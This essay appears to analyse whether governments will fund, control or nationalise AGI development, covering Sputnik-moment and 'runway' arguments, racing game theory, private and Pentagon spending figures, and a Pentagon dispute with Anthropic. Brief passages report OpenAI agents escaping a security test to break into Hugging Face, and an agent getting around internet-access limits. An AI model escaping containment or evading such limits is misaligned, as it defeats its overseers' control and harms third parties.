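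DeepMind is based in Britain, but Google owns it. The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly a twentieth as many as OpenAI's Texas site. Britain's stronger asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, sometimes before release. The government can use these tests to learn early what the models can do, but the institute doesn't give it the power to decide what happens to them.

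South Korea has the most ambitious programme among the Asian democracies. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. The goal was 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models, so the programme did not aim to overtake them. Teams were required to develop their models independently, and in January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver, partly because its model reused a component from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba.

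Japan has put most of its public AI money into chipmaking, but Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry also planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model. India's national AI programme, approved in 2024, has a budget of roughly $1.25 billion, which would buy about 40,000 chips at $30,000 each if spent on nothing else. The programme subsidises computing for start-ups and universities and supports models that work in Indian languages.

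Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Russia is badly placed to lead. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, and many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, develops Russia's GigaChat models, and Russian organisations can also adapt open models from China. Russia's intelligence services threaten the leading developers more than Sber does, because they could steal model weights and let Russia skip a training run it can't afford.

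## The argument that state funding will surge once AGI looks feasible

No government has publicly started a crash programme to build AGI. Several writers expect this to change once officials see that AGI is feasible. If it does, the fact that companies now build AI and governments buy it would be a poor guide to who builds AGI first. The writers disagree about what would convince officials and how much governments would then spend.

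### A Sputnik moment for AGI

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, wrote in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI* (2010) that he had the software, the team and a recipe for a human-level thinking machine, beginning with a virtual toddler, but lacked "proper funding". In an interview the next year, he described an event that might bring that funding, an AGI Sputnik moment. LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines this as an impressive demonstration that convinces the public and private organisations that AGI is practical. Goertzel hoped that such a demonstration would attract money to his own project, OpenCog.

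According to the wiki, the comparison with Sputnik doesn't imply that the money would come from governments. But Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, define a Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes human-level AGI in the near or medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". They were mainly interested in regulation, and argued that a ban after such a moment would come too late because some countries would carry on for the obvious benefits, research would move faster than treaty talks, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. They allowed that governments might have time to agree on controls if the demonstration turned out to be misleading and progress stalled.

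The original Sputnik caused alarm in the United States because the Soviet Union got there first, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead. American experts already thought satellites were feasible, and the United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955. By the same logic, if an American company showed that AGI was feasible, the Chinese government should be more alarmed than the American one. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, is a partial precedent. It beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called its victories China's Sputnik moment. China's State Council published its AI plan two months after the match, though officials must have started drafting it earlier.

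When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, but no US federal programme to build AGI followed. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind American ones, which is less alarming than being overtaken.

### The runway

Levin and Maas argue from the state of the research rather than from a single shock. The field reaches the "runway" once the main theoretical discoveries are complete. A state could then "sprint", spending enough to compress a decade or more of work into roughly three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo.

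Whether a sprint works depends on what Levin and Maas call the problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its economic output on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew yet which problems to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could list the problems, including enriching uranium and shaping explosives to compress the core, and give each to a separate team.

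Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate how much extra processors will speed up a computer, gives a rough version of this idea. Suppose a project would take $T$ years, teams can share out a fraction $p$ of the work, and money multiplies the number of teams by $N$. The project then takes

$$T\left(1-p+\frac{p}{N}\right)$$

years. With a hundred times as many teams, a ten-year project takes about five years if half the work is divisible, and about thirteen months if nine-tenths is. To finish in three and a half years, about two-thirds of the work has to be divisible. The formula flatters large projects, because it assumes that the hundredth team is as good as the first and that coordinating them costs nothing.

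Levin and Maas considered three possibilities in 2020. They thought the most likely was that AGI still needed basic research, after which a runway would appear. The second was that the field was already on the runway, because AGI needed only a much larger version of systems like OpenAI's GPT-3. In that case, governments had either missed their chance or started in secret. The third was that there would never be a runway, because one last discovery would suddenly make existing systems general at almost no cost.

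They doubted that the field was already on the runway because nobody was behaving as if it was. No AI laboratory had funding of even several billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a government sprint. This evidence was weaker than it seemed. Companies then greatly improved their models by scaling them up and adding new training methods, and many investors changed their minds within a few years. If the same approach leads to AGI, the field may already have been on the runway in 2020, and almost everyone with money overlooked it.

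Their case against a sudden final discovery is also thin. They note that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments all needed large-scale engineering. But they chose these examples for their size, which excludes discoveries like GCHQ's public-key encryption that needed only a few people with pencils.

### What a sprint would cost

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American economic output at their peak. In 2020, that share of output would have been about $80 billion a year. Levin and Maas compare this level of spending with that of projects that had less strategic urgency.

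| Project | Cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector | Under $33 million | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | $475 million | About 10 years |
| ITER fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion (projected) | 12 years |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $16 billion (projected) | 60 years |
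| Manhattan or Apollo, scaled to 2020 | $80 billion | 3.5 or 8 years |

The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the last row gives peak spending and the others give averages. Even so, the United States has twice spent on a much larger scale when it thought a rival might win. The American economy is now a little over $30 trillion, so 0.4% of it would be about $125 billion a year.

Levin and Maas also describe a sprint as a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, which would put it "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". In 2020 this implied roughly the same budget as the 0.4% figure, since Microsoft had just made headlines by investing $1 billion in OpenAI over several years. The two measures no longer match because the leading companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Ten times the budget of one of them would be a far larger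 share of the US economy than Apollo was.

### Six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas propose six kinds of evidence that a runway is near. They set no thresholds, so the last column is only a rough judgement.

| Sign | What to look for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | Partial. Researchers can name weaknesses, such as learning from experience, but disagree about the goal |
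| A "production function" | Reliable estimates of how much performance more compute, data or training time buys | Partial. More compute usually helps, but Grok 4 used far more than GPT-5 and scored lower |
| Capital intensity | Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent | Strong, though top researchers remain scarce |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways round each obstacle | Mixed. Many teams work on variants of one method |
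| Fast feedback | Quick tests of whether an idea works | Strong in mathematics and coding, weak for jobs that last months |
| Behaviour of insiders | Laboratories seeking and getting much more money, or governments turning nationalistic or funding companies secretively | Strong for companies, weaker for governments |

By these signs, the field is much closer to a runway than it was in 2020. Insiders' behaviour is the easiest sign to observe, but it can mislead, because a state that treats a rival's spending as evidence can copy the rival's mistake. American officials did this in the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation project helped win funding for Strategic Computing.

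Levin and Maas want researchers to develop such measures in public, even though a government might use them to decide when to start a crash programme to build AGI. They think it would be worse if states made the same guesses privately and an authoritarian government was the first to realise that such a programme could succeed.

### Would states be in a prisoner's dilemma?

While AGI looks distant, states lose little by cooperating on AI, and a state that cheats gains only a modest advantage, such as better tools for cyberattacks. Levin and Maas argue that once a sprint to AGI looks possible, states would face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They give no payoffs, so the numbers below are illustrative. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second.

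| | B holds back | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sprints** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by sprinting and 3 by holding back. If B sprints, A gets 2 by sprinting and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by sprinting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if neither wants domination, both sprint and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

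Governments would also be unsure whether the runway was real. Let $q$ be the probability that it is, and suppose that sprinting without a runway wastes resources worth half a point. Against a rival that holds back, sprinting gains one point if the runway is real, so it pays when

$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Against a rival that sprints, it gains two points, so it pays when

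$$2q > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{5}$$

Suspicion of the rival therefore lowers the confidence a state needs from 33% to 20%, so a sprint could begin before experts agree that AGI is feasible.

The weak point is the payoff of 4 for sprinting alone, which is right only if the winner can control its AGI and the loser can't steal it or attack the data centres first. If these dangers reduce the payoff to 2.5, a state should sprint only if it expects its rival to sprint. Inspections and reassurance could then prevent a race, which they couldn't do on their own in a prisoner's dilemma.

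A sprint would also last for years, so it may not be a one-off game. Each state could watch the other and respond, though how well this would work depends on what they can see. They couldn't tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is training an AGI.

### Predictions and proposals of a Manhattan Project

*The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, and officials in Washington to become more worried soon after. The trigger might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories. He expected a few hundred researchers then to move to a secure site, the leading companies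 to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner infers from two precedents that the US government will respond to AGI late and clumsily, but eventually on a huge scale. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of economic output. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

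The Covid response shows that Congress can spend quickly, but most of that money supported households and businesses. Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccines, cost roughly 1% as much as the main relief act of March 2020. The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison, though the United States decided to build the atomic bomb when much of the world was already at war. A trillion dollars in one year would be about 3% of American output, eight times the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

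At the end of 2026 the leading companies are still competitors and Congress has appropriated far less than these sums, though Aschenbrenner's timeline has another two years to run. His prediction is also hard to test, because Situational Awareness allows for a joint venture or defence contracts, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. If the prediction requires only close involvement by the security agencies, their classified networks and model tests already partly fulfil it. But there is little sign of a merged, publicly funded laboratory.

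In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only make recommendations to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the state would mainly be the funder. A year later Congress took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI.

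### Five premises

These writers differ about the trigger and the legal form, but the case for a surge in state funding needs roughly the same five premises:

1. People can see that AGI is feasible before anyone has built it.
2. The officials who control budgets believe it.
3. More money would bring AGI sooner.
4. Private investors won't supply enough.
5. The state prefers paying for development to buying the product or regulating it.

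If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, all five would hold with a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

This is too pessimistic about the surge itself, because officials who wrongly believed that money would speed up development might still spend it. Whether money actually speeds up development matters more for whether the surge would produce AGI.

### Seeing it and believing it

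Experts may keep disagreeing about whether AGI is feasible until it exists, so an official who waits for them to agree could wait until the question no longer matters. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A year later, the head of Nvidia said he thought AGI was already here.

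But officials often act without a consensus, and AI companies release better models every few months. A government that tests these models will probably notice if they approach human level at most kinds of work. The first premise is therefore plausible if AGI comes from steady improvement, but it fails if AGI comes from a sudden discovery or if a company keeps its best system secret.

Officials also have reason to distrust the people telling them that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment. It also sees the US government as their chief enabler, which would make talk of AGI partly a bid for state support. On a smaller scale, Goertzel sincerely believed in his recipe for AGI but wanted a Sputnik moment partly to fund it.

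A self-interested claim can still be true, and physicists who warned about the atomic bomb also wanted research money. The AI Now Institute also describes two effects of AGI talk that would work against a surge in state funding. Governments have an excuse to do nothing if it seems the race will continue whatever they do. Politicians who expect AGI to make all the scientific discoveries soon may even see less need to fund science.

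### What public money would add

The argument about speed was stronger in 2020, when an extra $80 billion a year would have far exceeded the budget of every AGI project in the world. American technology companies now spend several times that each year, largely on data centres for AI, so a programme on the scale of Apollo would add only a fraction to the total. In the short run it might add even less, because chip factories take years to build. A state that outbid companies for the same chips would mostly raise prices and move work from companies to its own programme.

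Governments could still remove obstacles that money alone can't, by speeding up permits for power stations or sharing classified data. Most of these measures cost little, so a state could bring AGI forward without a surge in funding, and a surge might bring it forward only slightly.

The claim that private capital will run short has held up worst. Levin and Maas assumed that only a few rich states could afford a sprint, but signs that AGI is close should also make private money easier to raise. The evidence that would persuade a finance ministry also persuades investors, who can act without a vote in Congress. Goertzel's original version of the Sputnik moment is stronger on this point because it left open who would pay.

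Private investors could still stop funding AGI before it is finished if the last stage costs trillions of dollars and the products don't earn enough. A government that feared China and thought AGI was feasible would then have a strong reason to step in, and it could buy data centres and hire staff cheaply. In that case, the surge in state funding would follow a crash in the AI industry.

Companies also have a security problem that money may not solve. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks that this alone makes a government project necessary. But the finding supports giving a private company guards, vetting and help from the intelligence agencies, which a state could do for much less than $80 billion a year.

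### Paying, buying or regulating

States have remained ordinary customers of most technologies with military uses, including steel, explosives, computing and the internet. The United States never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, even though armies can't fight without it. A state that wants a secret bomber can buy steel and power on the open market and keep only the design and the last stages of production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the supply chain. States do sometimes take over whole industries, but when Britain and France nationalised electricity in the 1940s, their reasons were mainly economic and political.

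Whether AGI is more like electricity or a bomb depends on how much an army has to add before it can use it. If a model needs secret data, special tools and months of adaptation before it can plan a battle, it is a raw material like electricity, and the state can protect what it adds. A model that can break into an enemy's networks on the day its training ends is already a weapon and, unlike electricity, is easy to copy.

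In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also argues that private control would be intolerable, because a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. This is a good reason for the state to want authority over the system, but it is not by itself a reason to fund it, since states usually control dangerous private activities through law.

He thinks regulation would be too slow once AI was improving itself, when officials might have to make life-or-death decisions every week. Goertzel and Pitt worried instead that no law could separate ordinary AI from early AGI. They mention a workshop where a dozen experts failed to agree on a test. A law can avoid this problem by setting a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked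 it in January 2025. But such a threshold can miss advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 would have fallen below Biden's.

Even if the state remains a customer, it could spend enormous sums. Situational Awareness gives the example of the B-29 bomber, which Boeing built for the government and which cost more than the Manhattan Project. The government also buys the F-35 from a private company. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, 1% of the $80 billion benchmark, so military buying could grow a hundredfold while the same companies kept training the models.

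## Where the money has come from since 2022

Most of the surge in AI funding since 2022 has been private. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, over four times as much as in 2022. The US government asked for tens of billions of dollars for AI computing for the first time in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, and Congress is unlikely to approve most of that money.

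### Spending year by year

The table is in billions of dollars. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. The Pentagon's figures are budget requests for fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Year | Capital expenditure, four companies | OpenAI, annualised revenue | Anthropic, annualised revenue | Pentagon request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
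| 2022 | 159 | Under 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 (AI) |
| 2023 | 155 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 (AI research) |
| 2024 | 251 | 6 | 1 | 1.8 (AI) |
| 2025 | 416 | 20 | 7 | 1.8 (AI) |
| 2026 | 720–740 (planned) | 50 (October) | 81 (October) | 13.4 (AI and autonomy) |
| 2027 | About 1,000 (forecast) | – | – | 102.5 (AI and autonomy) |

The 2022 capital expenditure figure comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which doesn't list the companies included. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and the 2025 figure comes from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the cloud analyst Charles Fitzgerald adds up the four companies' plans for 2026 and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

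These totals are an imperfect measure of AI spending because they include Amazon's warehouses and leave out Oracle, SpaceX and much of the computing that the four companies rent. Meta, for example, has agreed to rent a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana but owns only 20% of it. Epoch AI finds that combined spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months.

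OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI told investors in October that it was earning $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, but Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September. Anthropic's $81 billion comes from the filing for its share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By December 2025, OpenAI had raised $58 billion from investors since its founding and Anthropic had raised $27.3 billion (Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*). Anthropic then raised more than both totals combined in one week of November 2026.

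Public research money is tiny by comparison. Stanford University's AI Index counted about $1.7 billion of AI research funding by civilian federal agencies in 2022 and $1.8 billion in 2023. Even if this funding had grown tenfold by 2026, it would be less than 3% of what the four companies plan to spend.

### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Pentagon's figures rise partly because it changed what it counts. Until 2025 they cover spending labelled as AI, and from 2026 they also cover drones and other autonomous systems.

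The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $102.5 billion into $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified AI work and $500 million for demonstration projects. The drone money has little to do with AGI. WOWO's *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* links it to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have been overwhelming expensive defences.

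The $46 billion is better evidence that public funding is starting to surge. It would pay for government-owned data centres and chips, including a "strategic training core". If half of it went on chips at $30,000 each, the Pentagon could buy about 770,000, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The department would spread these chips across many sites and uses, but would have enough hardware to train a frontier model if it could find the staff.

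This money is new, and the amount differs between documents. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports $4.2 billion in the department's procurement tables and no funding for the programme in 2025 or 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan called AI Arsenal. The two figures are probably parts of the same build-up under different budget headings.

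All $46 billion is part of a separate $350 billion package. Republicans hoped to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). Republicans are also about to lose their majority, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*.

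The Senate's spending committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. The main investments listed in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* range from munitions to shipbuilding but do not include AI computing. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon argues reconciliation suits large one-off purchases. But a government that thought AGI was within reach would probably not leave funding for AI computing in reconciliation, the part of the budget least likely to pass.

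### Private spending on the scale of Apollo

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* equates a defence budget of $1,072.7 billion with 3.22% of American economic output, so in billions of dollars Apollo's peak share of 0.4% would now be

$$\frac{1{,}072.7}{0.0322} \times 0.004 \approx 133$$

a year. The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, so at that pace they get through a peak year of Apollo in just under two months. Their plans for the whole year come to about five and a half times the benchmark, or 2.2% of American output. The Pentagon's $46 billion is about a third of it.

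Vanguard's series shows that the big technology companies spent $97 billion on long-lived assets in 2020, which suggests that they could already have funded a sprint at $80 billion a year. Levin and Maas thought that year that such a sprint was beyond private means. The companies had no reason to spend the money on AGI, and it was fair to say then that no board would risk so much on an unproven technology. That changed once chatbots and coding tools had paying customers.

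Much of the spending still supports ordinary business. Google's data centres also run Search and YouTube, and Amazon's cloud division accounted for 72% of the company's capital expenditure in 2025, with most of the rest going to retail. Epoch AI notes that the companies don't disclose how much they spend on AI. But private spending would match Apollo if only 18% of the 2026 total counted as AI spending. A cruder method, which counts everything above the 2022 level as AI spending, gives about $570 billion, more than four times the Apollo benchmark.

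AI spending is larger than the spending on any one project to build AGI, because many of the new chips are used to answer customers' questions and several companies repeat one another's research. Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. At that rate, a full year's spending would be about 14% of the benchmark, a peak Apollo year. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $70 billion of computing and infrastructure costs over the next twelve months, which is more than half of the benchmark.

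### What followed each alarm

If demonstrations of powerful AI loosen public purses, the five biggest alarms since 2022 should have done so.

| Event | Private investors | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | More money, mostly after a year's delay | More control |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | A brief panic, then more money | More control from Washington, some money from Europe |
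| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More money | Voluntary testing |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Little change | Investigations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | More for the leading developers, doubts about data centres | Voluntary commitments and talks with China |

ChatGPT's success did not immediately raise total spending. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, increased its capital expenditure by 45% in 2023, but Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs. Google took more than a year to speed up its spending. Governments mainly wrote rules. China regulated public chatbots in 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and the European Union added general-purpose models to its draft AI Act.

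R1 alarmed investors because it seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Within weeks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $320 billion in 2025, and they ended up spending $416 billion. In April the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, but it later allowed sales again. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan three weeks after R1, at a summit scheduled months earlier, so R1 can't have had much influence on the plan.

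On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted access to it. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* dates the budget to 3 April, so the Pentagon's $46 billion request can't have been a response to the announcement. President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing followed in June. The four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July, though strong demand for computing probably contributed more to the increase than any one model.

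In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A US senator opened an investigation, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. The breach barely affected investment. By October the four companies' planned investment had fallen by at most $5 billion, and Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's cut to late deliveries by suppliers.

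GPT-6 Astra's release in September helped OpenAI attract investors, and The Paypers reports that the company has since sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The US government got six AI and chip companies to sign a voluntary statement on safety. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for "at least" $350 billion for defense (Defense Daily, *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense*). Trump asked for the same sum in November (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Neither the breach nor the first model that its developer's president called AGI had changed the amount requested since April.

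So far, investors have responded to the alarms with money, and governments with mostly weak controls. This is only moderate evidence against the forecast of a surge in public funding, because Google took more than a year to respond to ChatGPT with its own money, and a government should take longer. The Pentagon's 2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the first that officials could write after seeing Astra.

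### What could stop the private money

The companies are running short of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre builders could spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and be $163 billion short.

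They fill the gap by borrowing and selling shares. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects $400 billion more debt in 2027. Shareholders are less keen, and the biggest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

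Some of the money also returns to the companies that invest it. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). If Anthropic's sales disappointed, its suppliers would lose both a customer and the value of their investment, leaving them less to spend on the next data centre.

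Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk than its reliance on a few customers. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. But A News puts its commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. The cloud companies are building data centres based on such commitments, so they depend on a few AI developers staying solvent.

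Investors were still willing to pay when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November. They paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had planned to charge. The sale came to $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for shares sold by the founders. Anthropic also arranged a private sale of $26 billion of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total of $107 billion is about 80% of a peak year of Apollo spending and more than twice the Pentagon's stalled request for AI infrastructure. Most outlets called the public sale the largest in history, though SpaceX's June sale reached $86 billion including extra shares sold afterwards.

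Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Headlines that valued Anthropic at $2 trillion used the opening price. Anthropic had reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but $94 billion of this was an accounting effect of its own rising value on its financing agreements, and the remaining loss was nearly $10 billion.

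Demand was strong, but it can change quickly. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, some would value it at no more than $1.1 trillion, The Paypers reports. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest share sales, in which shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

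If private lenders pulled back, the US government could replace some of them through the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies it considers important to national defence. The office is authorised to lend up to $200 billion, but it would need more money from Congress to cover expected losses. The $350 billion package also includes a request for that money.

The developers could also choose to slow down. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Such pauses free staff and chips for safety work, but they have been short. By November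 both companies had released new flagship models.

Amodei promised at the share sale that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that going public makes this promise harder to keep, because shareholders expect growth and Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the computing commitments in its draft prospectus. This is a strong reason to doubt that Anthropic could halt sales for long, since it would still have to pay for the computing without the revenue to do so. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic could move chips from capability research to safety research, because the chips cost the same either way.

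Such a move would delay AGI less than it might seem, because the supply of chips is growing so fast. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its computing from capability to safety work, and its total grows by 72% a year, like the cloud companies' spending. Capability research gets back to its old level after $t$ years, where

$$0.8 \times 1.72^{t} = 1$$

which gives $t \approx 0.41$, or about five months.

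## How governments could take control of AGI, and how likely that is

A government can control the first AGI without building it. It can attach conditions to a contract, demand the right to approve releases, force a company to accept an order, or buy the company outright. By November 2026 the US government had mostly used the weaker of these methods on the leading developers. Estimates of the chance that a government project produces the first AGI range from about 11% to 40%, largely because the forecasters were answering different questions.

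### Seven means of control

The table runs from the weakest means to the strongest.

| Means | Who holds the weights | Who decides on training | Who can refuse a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms | The company, sometimes with a copy on government computers | The company | The company, within the contract |
| Security requirements | The company, in places the state approves | The company | The company, though the state can bar some customers |
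| Testing with a power to block | The company | The company | The state can refuse a release, and the company any use |
| Equity stake | The company | The board, where the state may have votes | Mostly the company |
| Compulsion | The company | The state, for the work it orders | The state, unless a court stops it |
| Consortium | Whoever the agreement names | A joint board | The joint board |
| Ownership | The state | The state | The state |

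The order is only approximate, because even a small shareholding can carry a veto over releases.

Governments can also gain strong control over AGI development by combining weaker powers. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) gives two examples of powers that fall short of control. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it if the president is worried about safety or security. In the other, a company that trains a militarily important model must give the government a copy. The first power doesn't get the government the system, and the second gives it no say in development. A government with both would be close to running the project, even if Congress had passed each one as a modest safeguard.

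### Purchase terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed how much a government can achieve by refusing to buy from an AI company, and how much the company can achieve by refusing to sell for purposes it dislikes.

Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February of endangering national security. In March the government declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

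Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one as retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department thought it had paid for. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

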